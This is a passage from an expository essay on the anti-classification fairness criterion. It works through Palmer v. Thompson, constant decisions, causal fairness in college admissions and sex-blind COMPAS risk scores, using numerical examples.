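Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected the majority's comparison. He argued that rights belong to individuals, so officials who keep one Black child out of the water because he is Black violate that child's rights, even if they keep everyone else out too. He quoted a 1948 ruling: "Equal protection of the laws is not achieved through indiscriminate imposition of inequalities."

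After the closure, Jackson admitted nobody to its pools, so changing a resident's race would not have changed the city's decision about that resident. The majority looked no further than this, but the dissenters asked why the council had chosen to close the pools. Jackson had run segregated pools for years and would almost certainly have kept them open if the courts had allowed segregation. Anti-classification applies only to the decisions a rule produces, so a rule that doesn't mention race can satisfy it even if the authority chose that rule because of race.

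### Motive after *Palmer*

The U.S. Supreme Court later changed its approach to motive, but still held that an unequal result alone does not make an official act unconstitutional. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police challenged a verbal skills test that Black candidates failed four times as often as white ones. Justice White, who had dissented in *Palmer*, wrote for the Court that challengers must show a discriminatory purpose, though an unequal result can be evidence of one.

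That made purpose decisive, which *Palmer* had seemed to rule out. White therefore read *Palmer* narrowly, as the Court's refusal to look behind the city's stated aims of keeping the peace and avoiding deficits. He added in a footnote that if *Palmer* suggested that purpose never matters, the Court's earlier cases contradicted it.

Justice Lewis Powell explained how to prove a discriminatory purpose in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A Chicago suburb with 27 Black residents out of 64,000 had refused to rezone land for subsidised housing that would probably have been racially integrated. Powell wrote that challengers must show that a discriminatory purpose was "a motivating factor", but not that it was the main or only one. They can point to the decision's effects, the history behind it, the order of events, departures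 from the usual procedure and what officials said at the time. If they succeed, the authority can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. The suburb won. It had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959 and had handled the request in the usual way.

Jackson would have had a harder time under this test. The pools stayed shut in the summer of 1963, a year after the first court ruling against segregation, and the mayor had publicly pledged to keep the races apart. To defend the closure, the city would have had to show that it would have shut the pools anyway, even though it had been willing to run them at a loss when they were segregated. Its forecast of larger losses assumed that white residents would stay away from integrated pools. The city was like an employer whose customers dislike being served by women. Even the majority in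 *Palmer* agreed that officials may not deny constitutional rights to save money or avoid public hostility.

### Why a constant decision always passes

The majority's reasoning about equal treatment has a simple mathematical counterpart. Suppose a rule gives everyone the same decision c, which may be yes, no or a fixed chance in a lottery:

d(x, a) = c for every x and a.

If two people i and j have xᵢ = xⱼ, then dᵢ = c = dⱼ, which satisfies Patty and Penn's condition. The function version used by Corbett-Davies and Goel also holds, since d(x, a) = c = d(x, a′). Both results hold regardless of what x contains or whether the decision benefits anyone. Patty and Penn therefore describe anti-classification as "trivially satisfiable" and call this a pathology. This pathology is the basis of the triviality problem, the objection that useless or harmful rules can fully satisfy the criterion.

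The plaintiffs in Jackson wanted the swimming pools open to everyone, and the council wanted them closed. Either policy treats everyone the same, so anti-classification gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Anti-classification does little to ensure that a rule is good. Suppose men and women take a test with three possible scores. That makes six kinds of applicant, and an employer can say yes or no to each kind, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. A rule that satisfies anti-classification gives men and women with the same score the same decision, which leaves 2³ = 8 rules.

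| Who gets hired | Constant decision? | Can a higher score cost someone the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | yes | no |
| High scorers | no | no |
| Middle and high scorers | no | no |
| Everyone | yes | no |
| Low scorers | no | yes |
| Middle scorers | no | yes |
| Low and middle scorers | no | yes |
| Low and high scorers | no | yes |

Only two of the eight rules use the test and never penalise a better score. One of the other six is to hire only the lowest scorers.

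With ten possible scores there are 1,048,576 rules, of which 1,024 pass. Anti-classification is therefore demanding in the sense that it excludes 99.9 percent of rules. But only nine of the 1,024 that pass use the scores sensibly. Two give everyone the same decision, and the other 1,013 reject some applicants while hiring others who scored lower.

Any rule at all, even "hire only men", also satisfies Patty and Penn's version when no two applicants have the same permissible traits. Suppose 200 people apply and each answers 20 yes-or-no questions. There are about a million possible sets of answers and 19,900 pairs of applicants. If every set is equally likely, the chance that even one pair matches is about 2 percent. Real answers cluster, so matches would be more common, but adding questions soon makes them rare again. The function version excludes "hire only men" even when no two applicants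 match, but a constant decision satisfies both versions.

### Two employers who hire nobody

Jackson's council had to vote to close its pools, but an employer who can't tell people apart can end up making the same decision about everyone just by following his own interests.

The prejudiced employer who reads applications without names is one example. As before, he gains 1 from a good hire and loses 2 on a bad one. If women make up half the applicants at every score and his distaste for each woman he hires is 2.4, he needs the probability that an applicant is qualified to be at least 1.07. No probability exceeds 1, so he rejects even applicants he knows to be qualified. When he could see the names, he hired the thirty men above his ordinary bar of two-thirds and no women. With the names hidden, he rejects those men too, and the women are no better off. His preferences resemble the council's,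 since he would rather hire no one than hire from a group that is half women.

An employer with no prejudice at all can end up in the same place. In an example from Patty and Penn, half the men and half the women pass a test. Of those who pass, 80 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women are qualified. The bar is again two-thirds, so an employer who can see applicants' sex hires the men who passed and nobody else. A blind employer has to use the average. If w is the share of women among the applicants, the estimate for anyone who passed is

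(1 − w) × 0.80 + w × 0.60 = 0.80 − 0.20w.

This stays above two-thirds as long as women make up less than two-thirds of the applicants. The table shows what happens with 1,000 applicants on either side of that point.

| | Women are 50 percent of applicants | Women are 80 percent of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women who passed | 250 and 250 | 100 and 400 |
| Qualified among those who passed | 350 of 500 (70 percent) | 320 of 500 (64 percent) |
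| Trait-aware employer hires | 250 men | 100 men |
| Trait-aware employer's gain | 100 | 40 |
| Blind employer hires | all 500 who passed | nobody |
| Blind employer's gain | 50 | 0 |

When the sexes apply in equal numbers, blindness opens the job to 250 women, 150 of them qualified, but leaves the employer somewhat worse off. When women are 80 percent of the applicants, blindness helps no one, because the best rule open to the blind employer is to hire nobody. He would lose 40 by hiring everyone who passed and more by hiring those who failed. The 100 men therefore lose their jobs, and the 240 qualified women who passed are still out of work.

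The two employers each received a stack of applications without names and rejected them all, so an outsider who saw only the results could not tell them apart.

### What other fairness criteria make of a constant decision

A constant decision can also satisfy criteria other than anti-classification. Patty and Penn define three that compare results between groups. Demographic parity requires that men and women be hired at equal rates. Error rate balance requires that qualified men and women have the same chance of being hired, and that unqualified men and women have the same chance of being rejected. Predictive parity requires that the men and women who are hired be equally likely to be qualified, and that those who are rejected be equally likely to be unqualified.

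Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are qualified. Each cell gives the percentage for men and then for women.

| | Hire everyone | Hire nobody | Toss a coin for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants hired | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Qualified applicants hired | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Unqualified applicants rejected | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 50, 50 |
| Hires who are qualified | 50, 30 | no hires | 50, 30 |
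| Rejected applicants who are unqualified | no rejections | 50, 70 | 50, 70 |

All three rules satisfy demographic parity and error rate balance. They fail predictive parity because the two groups have different shares of qualified people, and a decision that ignores all information leaves those shares unchanged. If the shares were equal, the constant decisions would also satisfy predictive parity.

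In Patty and Penn's hiring example, half of the men and half of the women are qualified. An employer who hires all 1,000 applicants treats everyone alike, equalises hiring rates and balances the errors, and the same share of the men and women he hires are qualified. He also hires 500 unqualified people and loses 500 units. The triviality problem is therefore a poor reason to give up anti-classification in favour of equal hiring rates or equal error rates, which have the same problem. Patty and Penn acknowledge that a rule can satisfy demographic parity without responding to any data.

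### Levelling down

The council and the two employers all reached equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone. Philosophers call this levelling down, and the standard discussion of it is Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995). Parfit argues that anyone who believes inequality is bad in itself must accept that removing an inequality is always an improvement in one respect, however it is done. On this view, it would be in one way better if someone blinded all the sighted people, even though this would do nothing for the blind. Many people find that absurd, and Parfit calls the problem the Levelling Down Objection.

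Egalitarians can reply that they value other things besides equality, so they would also condemn the blinding on balance. Parfit (2012) thinks this doesn't answer the objection, because a moral theory can lead to the right overall verdict and still be implausible about which facts count in favour of an outcome.

The objection doesn't apply directly to anti-classification, because anti-classification concerns how deciders treat people and allows very unequal results. Parfit describes a kind of egalitarian who escapes the objection by holding that dividing things unequally can be unjust, but that there is reason to remove an inequality only when doing so helps the people who are worse off. A supporter of anti-classification could likewise condemn segregated pools without finding anything good in closed ones. That would be reasonable, but it adds a condition that the formal definition lacks.

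Parfit also distinguishes two kinds of justice. Comparative justice depends on how a person's treatment compares with other people's, so someone who treats everyone equally unjustly commits no comparative injustice. Non-comparative justice depends only on facts about that person, such as what she deserves. Anti-classification is purely comparative. In *Palmer*, Marshall argued that officials wrong a Black child when they close a pool because of his race, however they treat other children. His argument appeals to something closer to non-comparative justice.

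Levelling down is also common in machine learning. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a screening system that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can catch more of them by treating uncertain cases among Black patients as high risk, but this also produces more false alarms. At some point the harm from additional false alarms outweighs the benefit, and a gap may remain. The developers can still close it by missing more cancers among white patients, which helps nobody.

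Many standard methods achieve equality partly by making one group worse off. They look for the most accurate model that makes the groups equal, and they usually lose the least accuracy by changing the least certain decisions in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, part of the equality came from worse results for the group that had been doing better. This doesn't show up in the usual reports, which give only the gap between the groups, because the gap shrinks whether one group's results improve or the other's get worse.

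Those methods aim at equal results, but a blind rule that must also produce equal results has even less room to help anyone. Return to the test that 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women pass. Let a blind employer hire a share q₁ of the people who pass and a share q₀ of those who fail. The hiring rate is 0.6q₁ + 0.4q₀ for men and 0.4q₁ + 0.6q₀ for women, so the gap between them is

0.2 × (q₁ − q₀).

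The gap disappears only if q₁ = q₀, so that passing the test doesn't affect an applicant's chance of being hired. The employer can then hire everyone, hire no one or hold a lottery. A finer range of scores gives him more options, but if men do better throughout the range, he can equalise the rates only by ignoring the scores or by sometimes preferring a lower score to a higher one. Some stricter versions of anti-classification force a constant decision without also requiring equal results, as the college admissions case will show.

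### How much the objection proves

Defenders of anti-classification can answer that it restricts the means people use without telling them what to aim for. Anyone can obey a ban on lying by keeping silent, and people don't count that against the ban. An employer already has a reason not to reject everybody, because he needs workers, so the rule only has to govern how he chooses.

That is a good answer whenever refusing everyone hurts the person who decides. It fails for Jackson's councillors, who evidently preferred no pools to shared ones. It also doesn't fully cover the unprejudiced employer, who hires nobody because he wants good workers. A defender might accept that outcome, arguing that the 100 men would have got their jobs only because they were men. But accepting it leaves 80 qualified men out of work and no woman better off.

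Others treat anti-classification as necessary but not sufficient. Patty and Penn lean this way when they describe it as a minimal but clear attempt to reduce taste-based discrimination. People who hold this view have to say what else a fair rule needs, and accuracy is not enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that if fewer than 1 percent of people have a certain cancer, a program that declares everyone healthy is right more than 99 percent of the time. Weighing errors by the harm they do is better, since a missed cancer is far worse than a false alarm. But the blind employer with mostly female applicants already weighs the consequences of his errors and still hires nobody.

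Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting minimum standards for each group, for instance that a screening system must catch at least a given share of the cancers in every group. Such a minimum rules out refusing everyone. It still allows accepting everyone, though a limited number of jobs or hospital beds usually prevents that. It also has a cost. If the unprejudiced employer had to hire a minimum share of each sex, he would have to take on people at a loss, and someone would have to decide whether he or the public should pay.

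Reviewing motives, as American courts have done since *Washington v. Davis*, is a direct response to what happened in Jackson. Yet it does nothing about the employer who, for innocent reasons, hires nobody. It also gives up one of anti-classification's practical advantages, that outsiders can check a rule without knowing what anyone was thinking. Justice White needed years of newspaper reports and sworn statements to judge Jackson's motives, and his evidence would have been much weaker if the mayor had said less.

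Fairness requires some constant decisions, such as offering a vaccine to every child in a city or giving every adult in a country one vote. When people cannot divide a good, Parfit notes, fairness may require a lottery with equal chances for everyone. The fault in Jackson's decision was that it took away something useful, and that the council made it to keep Black and white residents apart. The fault can't be that the decision was the same for everyone, since opening the pools to all would have been the same for everyone too.

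A rule against taking useful things away would go too far, and this worried two of the justices who voted for Jackson. Chief Justice Warren Burger thought cities would hesitate to open new facilities if they could never close them. Justice Harry Blackmun asked the plaintiffs' lawyer whether Jackson would have to run its pools forever, even if the losses grew every year. The lawyer said it would if racial problems caused the losses, which Blackmun found disturbing. Marshall did not think the plaintiffs' case depended on that answer. Courts can revise their orders, he wrote, so a city could still close a pool if it showed a proper reason and did not merely predict that integration would be expensive.

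## College admissions: what happens when the rule also covers indirect influence

A college that deletes race from its application files satisfies anti-classification, but race can still affect admissions through the test scores, addresses and school records that remain. Computer scientists have defined several versions of the rule that extend the ban on using race to these proxies. In a standard example, the strictest versions require the college to give every applicant the same chance of admission.

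### What counts as a proxy

If a proxy is any permissible trait that carries information about race, almost everything in an application is one. Suppose 100 applicants from Group A and 100 from Group B take an admissions test. Most of Group B attended worse schools, so only 40 of them score high, compared with 60 from Group A. A low scorer then has a 60 percent chance of belonging to Group B, compared with 50 percent for applicants overall. The test score is therefore a proxy, and a college that banned every such proxy might have nothing left to base its decisions on.

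Banning only strong proxies requires someone to decide how strong is too strong, and traits that reveal little about race on their own can reveal a lot together. A trait can also be closely correlated with race and still be what the college needs to know. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2026), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, suggest asking whether using a trait would be legitimate even if it turned out to be substantially correlated with the protected one. They leave the answer to ethical judgement and knowledge of the field, which seems right, since a correlation can't show whether using a trait is legitimate.

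Deleting a proxy isn't always the best remedy either. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to turn away Black borrowers and therefore judges everyone by ZIP code alone. Black and white borrowers in the same ZIP code default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live where defaults are common. The bank can refuse many Black applicants whose incomes and credit histories would qualify them. The harm comes from ignoring this information, so adding it would help more than just removing ZIP code.

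### Changing an applicant's race from the start

Causal versions of the rule depend on whether the decision would have been different if the applicant's race had been different, not on whether a trait is correlated with race. To apply the ordinary rule, one changes the race recorded in the file and keeps the test score the same. Counterfactual fairness requires imagining that the applicant had belonged to the other group all along, so the score may change too.

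Let D be the actual decision and D(a′) the decision the same person would have received as a member of group a′. Counterfactual fairness requires

Pr(D(a′) = 1 | x, a) = Pr(D = 1 | x, a)

for every test score x and every pair of groups a and a′. Among applicants of the same race with the same score, the share the college admits must equal the share it would have admitted if their race had been different.

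Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, work with a simple diagram of admissions:

- Race affects education, meaning an applicant's opportunities before college.
- Education affects academic preparation, and both affect the test score.
- The committee sees only race and the test score, and decides on that basis.
- Preparation and the decision both affect whether the applicant eventually graduates.

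A committee may object to some of these influences and accept others. It might consider it fair for good schools to help applicants by preparing them better, but unfair for them to help through test coaching, which raises scores without improving preparation. Path-specific fairness lets the committee forbid only the path race → education → test score → decision, while still allowing race to affect admission through preparation.

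The equations behind the paper's simulation show the difference. If E stands for education and M for preparation, the test score is

50 + 4E + 4M + E × M, plus or minus some luck.

An applicant from the disadvantaged group with average luck throughout has an E and M of 0, so she scores 50. In the other group, her E and M would both have been 1, and she would have scored 59. If her race changes only along the forbidden route, her better education counts towards the test but her preparation stays at 0, and she scores 54. Counterfactual fairness therefore compares her treatment at 50 with the treatment she would have received at 59, and path-specific fairness compares it with the treatment at 54.

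If the committee forbids only the direct effect of race on the decision, the applicant's score stays at 50 when her race is hypothetically changed. The committee must then treat a score of 50 the same in both groups, as ordinary anti-classification requires.

### Why everyone gets the same chance

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, in common settings, only a constant decision satisfies these causal rules. The example of the 200 applicants above shows why. Suppose the applicants differ in how they would have scored as members of each group, and both groups contain the same mix of people.

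| Score as a member of Group A | Score as a member of Group B | People in every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 30 |
| High | Low | 30 |
| Low | High | 10 |
| Low | Low | 30 |

This gives the 60 high scorers in Group A and the 40 in Group B. The college sees only each applicant's group and actual score, so it has four chances of admission to set. Of the 60 high scorers in Group A, 30 would also have scored high in Group B and 30 would have scored low. Their chance of admission must therefore be halfway between the chances of Group B's high and low scorers. The same reasoning for the other three profiles gives

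d(high, A) = 0.50 × d(high, B) + 0.50 × d(low, B)

d(low, A) = 0.25 × d(high, B) + 0.75 × d(low, B)

d(high, B) = 0.75 × d(high, A) + 0.25 × d(low, A)

d(low, B) = 0.50 × d(high, A) + 0.50 × d(low, A).

Suppose the profile with the best chance of admission is a high scorer in Group B, with a chance of 80 percent. By the third equation, 80 percent is an average of the two chances in Group A. Neither of those can be above 80 percent, so both must equal it. By the fourth equation, the chance for low scorers in Group B is an average of the same two chances, so it is also 80 percent. All four profiles therefore have the same chance, and the argument works the same way whichever profile has the best chance. The general proof follows the same steps with more scores and more groups.

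Subtracting the equations also shows this. The advantage of a high score over a low one in Group A must be a quarter of the advantage in Group B, which must itself be a quarter of the advantage in Group A. Each advantage is then a sixteenth of itself, so both are zero.

The college can't tell whom to compensate. Half of the low scorers in Group B would have scored high in Group A, and the other half would have scored low in either group. If the college admits the first half, it also has to admit the second half, and then the low scorers in Group A who resemble them.

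The result doesn't depend on assuming that ten people in every hundred would have scored higher in Group B, which may look implausible given that group's worse schools. If the four rows of the table were 40, 20, 0 and 40, the equations would be different, but all four chances would still have to be equal.

The ordinary rule permits a constant decision, as in the case of Jackson's closed pools, but it also lets the college admit by test score. In this example, the causal rule permits only a constant decision. If the college has room for half its applicants and wants to fill its places, it must hold a lottery that gives each applicant a 50 percent chance.

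### When the college still has a choice

The theorem does allow decisions to depend on traits that race doesn't affect. If the application also records age, and race has no influence on age, the college may favour older or younger applicants but must still ignore their test scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues regard this as an unintended consequence of the mathematics, and probably no college would want such a policy.

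The college can also use scores if a change of race would move everyone's score by the same amount. Suppose belonging to Group B lowers every applicant's score by ten points. Cutoffs of 80 for Group A and 70 for Group B then satisfy the rule, because anyone who meets their own group's cutoff would also have met the other group's if their race were different. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect uniform effects to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores in different ways.

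Their own simulation comes close to this exception. Along the forbidden route, moving from the disadvantaged group to the other one adds 4 + M points to the test score, and M differs from person to person. M affects the gain only because the score's equation multiplies education by preparation. Without that term, everyone would gain exactly four points, and the committee could lower the disadvantaged group's bar by four points. Unequal effects are more realistic, so this is no reason to dismiss the theorem, but it shows how sensitive an exact requirement can be to a detail that no admissions office could measure.

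A looser requirement would let the college give some weight to scores. If, in the example, an applicant's chance of admission may differ by up to ten percentage points from what it would have been in the other group, a high score can raise that chance by at most 27 points. That is better than a lottery, but the college would still have to reject many high scorers while admitting low scorers. In the 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel maintain that the spirit of their criticism also applies to approximate rules.

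The college could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by applying the rule to broader groups of applicants. The theorem assumes that fairness must hold for every combination of race and score. The college could require only that Group B's overall admission rate would have been the same if its members had belonged to Group A. In the example, this means equal admission rates. The college could then admit 50 high scorers from Group A, and 40 high scorers and 10 low scorers from Group B. But it would be using race openly, and an individual applicant could no longer complain that a different race would have changed the decision.

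Permitting more paths helps only if the college has useful information that the forbidden paths don't reach. In the diagram, forbidding just the path through test coaching forces a lottery, because the test score is the committee's only academic information. If the committee could measure preparation directly, it could admit the best-prepared applicants without violating the ban. A college concerned about how coaching affects test scores may therefore benefit more from a better measure of preparation than from a stricter definition of fairness.

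### Doubts about race as a cause

All of this assumes that it makes sense to ask how an applicant would have scored if she had been of another race. Many statisticians hold that there is "no causation without manipulation", and nobody can manipulate a person's race. A white applicant who had been Black might also have had different parents, a different neighbourhood and a different school, and it isn't obvious which of these differences should count as part of the change in race. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's objection to splitting a person into protected and permissible parts is even stronger here.

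Nilforoshan and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing only what the decision-maker perceives, for example by putting a different name on a job application. This makes the question precise, but it tests only for the direct effect of race, which the ordinary rule already covers. A new name doesn't change the applicant's schooling or test score, so the experiment can't measure the indirect effects that the causal rules were meant to cover.

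The causal rules are also much harder to check than the ordinary one, which takes only a pair of files that differ only in the applicant's group. To check counterfactual fairness, an outsider would need something like the table above of four sorts of people, which nobody can observe because each person belongs to one group and gets one score. Two experts who disagree about how schooling affects test scores could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same admissions policy.

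The causal rules prohibit the use of ordinary test scores, but they can also allow deliberate discrimination by proxy. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, an employer wants to avoid hiring people who will take parental leave, and tries to predict who will from the age and sex on their applications. The protected trait is future parental leave, which has no effect on anything in the application. Changing it would leave the decision the same, so the employer's policy satisfies counterfactual fairness. The causal rules prohibit a proxy only if the protected trait helped to produce it, but an employer can discriminate using any trait that predicts the protected one.

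### What the lottery costs

Suppose the members of an admissions committee all want more students from Group B and more high scorers, but disagree about how to weigh the two aims. With 100 places, the lottery admits on average 50 students from Group B and 50 high scorers. The committee could instead admit 48 high scorers from Group A, and 40 high scorers and 12 low scorers from Group B, for a total of 52 students from Group B and 88 high scorers. Every member would prefer this result, however they weigh the two aims. Economists call a policy strongly Pareto dominated when everyone concerned prefers the same feasible alternative.

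Nilforoshan and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a college with 100,000 applicants, a third of them from a disadvantaged group, and room for half. Both counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness led to a lottery. Under the paper's equations, a randomly chosen student from the disadvantaged group graduates about 50 percent of the time if admitted, and one from the other group about 67 percent. The lottery would admit about 16,700 disadvantaged students and produce about 31,000 graduates in all. Admitting the top half of each group by test score would admit as many disadvantaged students and produce more graduates. If the college then moved a few places from the other group to the disadvantaged one, it would have more disadvantaged students and more graduates than under the lottery.

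Nilforoshan and colleagues also proved a more general result about causal rules that don't force a lottery. One such rule requires that applicants who would graduate if admitted have the same chance of admission in every group, and likewise for those who would not graduate. For almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies this rule is strongly Pareto dominated. This is because the best policies set one bar for each group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, raising one bar means lowering the other, so a committee can usually adjust the bars to meet one of the rule's two conditions, but not both.

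How much the college loses by holding a lottery depends on what it values. The simulated committee counts its own graduates, although rejected applicants may graduate elsewhere. In the paper's equations, admission raises the chance of graduating from 38 to 50 percent for an applicant whose preparation is 0, and from 82 to 88 percent for one whose preparation is 2. A committee that cared about how much admission helped students would have less reason to prefer high scorers, so it would lose less by holding a lottery.

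The comparison also assumes that the college may use race, because the policies that beat the lottery on both counts set different admission standards for different groups. If the college in the example must treat applicants with equal scores the same, it can admit more high scorers than the lottery would only by accepting fewer students from Group B. If it admits all 100 high scorers, for instance, it gets 40 students from Group B. Nilforoshan and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest where race-conscious admissions are legal.

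Jørgensen and colleagues would rather adjust the college's goal than restrict its policy. They simulated a mathematics department that admitted half of its 100,000 applicants and wanted as many graduates as possible. They then subtracted 0.07 of a graduate from the value of each majority student, so that a college that already knew the test scores would gain nothing by also knowing race.

| | Original goal | Adjusted goal |
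|---|---|---|
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students who graduate | 5,067 | 5,461 |
| All students who graduate | 25,670 | 25,573 |

The adjustment replaced 2,057 majority students with minority students and reduced the number of graduates by 97. That is a small loss, but the size of the adjustment depends on a prior judgement that the test score is what the college may legitimately respond to. If it may legitimately respond to the chance of graduating, the original goal needs no adjustment. The department also used race to choose its students, so a college that may not use race could not copy the policy.

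### A college that wants diversity but may not use race

In 2016, in *Fisher v. University of Texas*, the Supreme Court still allowed American colleges some use of race in admissions to promote diversity. According to the 2023 version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper, the Court's 2023 decision in *SFFA v. Harvard* bars colleges from explicitly considering race. They may still consider "an applicant's discussion of how race affected the applicant's life" and seek other kinds of diversity, such as economic or geographic diversity.

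The ban is much closer to the ordinary rule than to the causal ones. A college may keep using test scores that reflect unequal schooling, so the ban doesn't push it towards a lottery. The permission to consider essays is harder to express in formal terms. A college might admit an applicant because her essay shows how she dealt with discrimination, or it might read the essay only to find out her race. Both policies treat identical files identically, so the formal rule doesn't distinguish between them. To tell them apart, one would have to know why the college valued the essay.

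A college that may not use group membership but still wants a diverse class has to pursue diversity through the information it may use. Chan and Eyster analysed this case in *Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality* (1999), a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2003 under a slightly different title. In their model, the college wants both quality and diversity in its students, and one group of applicants is better qualified on average. When the college may use group membership, it admits the best-qualified applicants from each group. Under a ban, it generally becomes less selective within both groups and chooses partly at random.

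With the 200 applicants, for example, a college that fills its 100 places with high scorers admits 40 students from Group B. If it may use race, it can admit one more by replacing a high scorer from Group A with a low scorer from Group B. If it may not use race, it can only replace high scorers with low scorers regardless of group. Group B makes up 40% of high scorers and 60% of low scorers, so the college has to replace five high scorers, on average, to gain one student from Group B.

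Suppose the college would give up six high scorers for each of the first five extra students from Group B, two for each of the next five, and none after that.

| | Students from Group B | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| College may use race | 50 | 90 |
| College may not use race | 45 | 75 |
| College may not use race and stops seeking diversity | 40 | 100 |
| Lottery | 50 | 50 |

The ban leaves this college with fewer students from Group B and fewer high scorers. It now admits three-quarters of the high scorers and a quarter of the low scorers, chosen at random. A college willing to give up only two high scorers for each extra student from Group B would move from the first row of the table to the third, losing ten students from Group B and gaining ten high scorers. Chan and Eyster show more generally that, in their model, a ban always reduces diversity but may raise or lower average quality.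 They add that where a total ban raises average quality, a partial ban may raise it further.

The college in the model knowingly makes this sacrifice, but a real admissions office might respond differently, for example by recruiting in new places or finding information that predicts success without favouring Group A. The model is still a reason to read enrolment figures cautiously after a ban. If a college's share of Group B students hardly changes, the college may have found better ways to recognise talent, or it may have become much less selective. The first and last rows of the table have the same share of Group B students but very different numbers of high scorers, so one also needs to know how well qualified the new students are to tell which has happened.

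A computer model can make the same trade less visibly. Lipton and colleagues studied methods that use the protected trait during training but not when making decisions. In their hiring simulation, such a method led a model to favour applicants with long hair. They also tested one on records of about 9,000 past applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained two models on the altered records, an ordinary one and one meant to even out admission rates without using an applicant's sex in its decisions.

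The remaining data, such as home country and field of interest, predicted sex only slightly better than chance. The second model still used these weak clues, and tended to raise applicants who resembled the women in the data and lower those who resembled the men. Although this correction was intended to help women, five of the 43 applicants it switched from admitted to rejected were women whose files looked more like men's.

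The correction also achieved little. With the ordinary model, women's admission rate was 71.4 percent of men's. The method could raise this to 77.6 percent at most. Setting a separate cutoff for each sex raised it to 78.3 percent at the same accuracy, or to almost 100 percent if accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On two of five public data sets, the method made the groups' rates slightly less equal. Lipton and colleagues attribute such failures to the approximations in that method, but their proof that separate cutoffs do at least as well applies to every method of this type.

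These methods also give a college a reason to collect information that reveals an applicant's group but has no bearing on how well the applicant will do, because the model can even out admission rates more easily when the remaining data predict the protected trait better. A ban on the trait can therefore lead to more use of proxies. Setting a separate bar for each group would remove that incentive, but *SFFA v. Harvard* forbids doing this by race.

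## Risk scores for defendants that ignore sex

Many American courts consult a risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial or what sentence to impose. A score that ignores sex satisfies anti-classification because it is the same for a man and a woman with the same record. In many places, however, women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so the same score can mean a lower risk for a woman than for a man. Corbett-Davies and Goel use this as a leading example of how anti-classification can hurt a group it is meant to protect.

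### What a seven meant in Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that rates a person's risk of reoffending from one to ten. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. The analysis became famous for finding that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk more often than white ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel used the same data to compare men and women.

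Fewer than 50 percent of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and this two-point difference persisted across the range of scores. Sorting people into ten bands hides differences within each band, so a small mismatch would be normal even for a good score. But Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that rounding scores into bands can never produce a gap of more than one point.

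Downey's *Fairness by Gender* quotes ProPublica's estimates that 47.5 percent of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. Research Outreach describes a study by the legal scholar Melissa Hamilton of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, and reports that sex predicts reoffending better than other variables that risk tools commonly include.

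The overstatement comes from the same averaging that misled the blind employer. Most people with a given record are men, so a blind score is close to the men's rate, which is too high for the women.

ProPublica's figures give a sense of the size of the error. About 81 percent of the defendants in the data were men. If men made up the same share of the high-risk group, the blended rate would be

0.81 × 61.2 + 0.19 × 47.5 = 58.6 percent.

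That is 11 points too high for the women but less than 3 points too low for the men. COMPAS's formula is secret, so this calculation illustrates how any score that ignores sex behaves, not how COMPAS produced its numbers.

### Who goes to jail under one bar

Corbett-Davies and Goel set the risk threshold for detention before trial at the cost of detaining someone divided by the value of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, the court should detain anyone whose risk is at least 50 percent.

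In a hypothetical population, 800 men and 200 women are awaiting trial. Each person's "risk" is the chance that they will commit a crime if released.

| Record | Men | Women | Men's risk | Women's risk | Blind estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 320 | 80 | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Medium | 240 | 60 | 48% | 28% | 44% |
| Heavy | 240 | 60 | 60% | 40% | 56% |

With a detention threshold of 50 percent, a court using the score that ignores sex detains everyone with a heavy record, including 60 women whose risk is 40 percent, and releases 240 men whose risk is 48 percent. A court using a score that accounts for sex detains only the men with heavy records. In the next table, each prevented crime adds two units and each detention subtracts one.

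| Policy | Men detained | Women detained | Crimes prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind score, bar of 50% | 240 | 60 | 168 | 36 |
| Trait-aware score, bar of 50% | 240 | 0 | 144 | 48 |
| Trait-aware score, preventing as many crimes as the blind one | 290 | 0 | 168 | 46 |

The trait-aware court keeps 60 women out of jail but allows 24 more crimes, which is worthwhile at the stated values. A court unwilling to accept any more crime could instead detain 50 men from the medium group in place of the 60 women, which would reduce the number of people detained by ten without increasing crime. This is the improvement Corbett-Davies and Goel mean when they say that using sex could reduce detention, particularly of women, and protect the public equally well.

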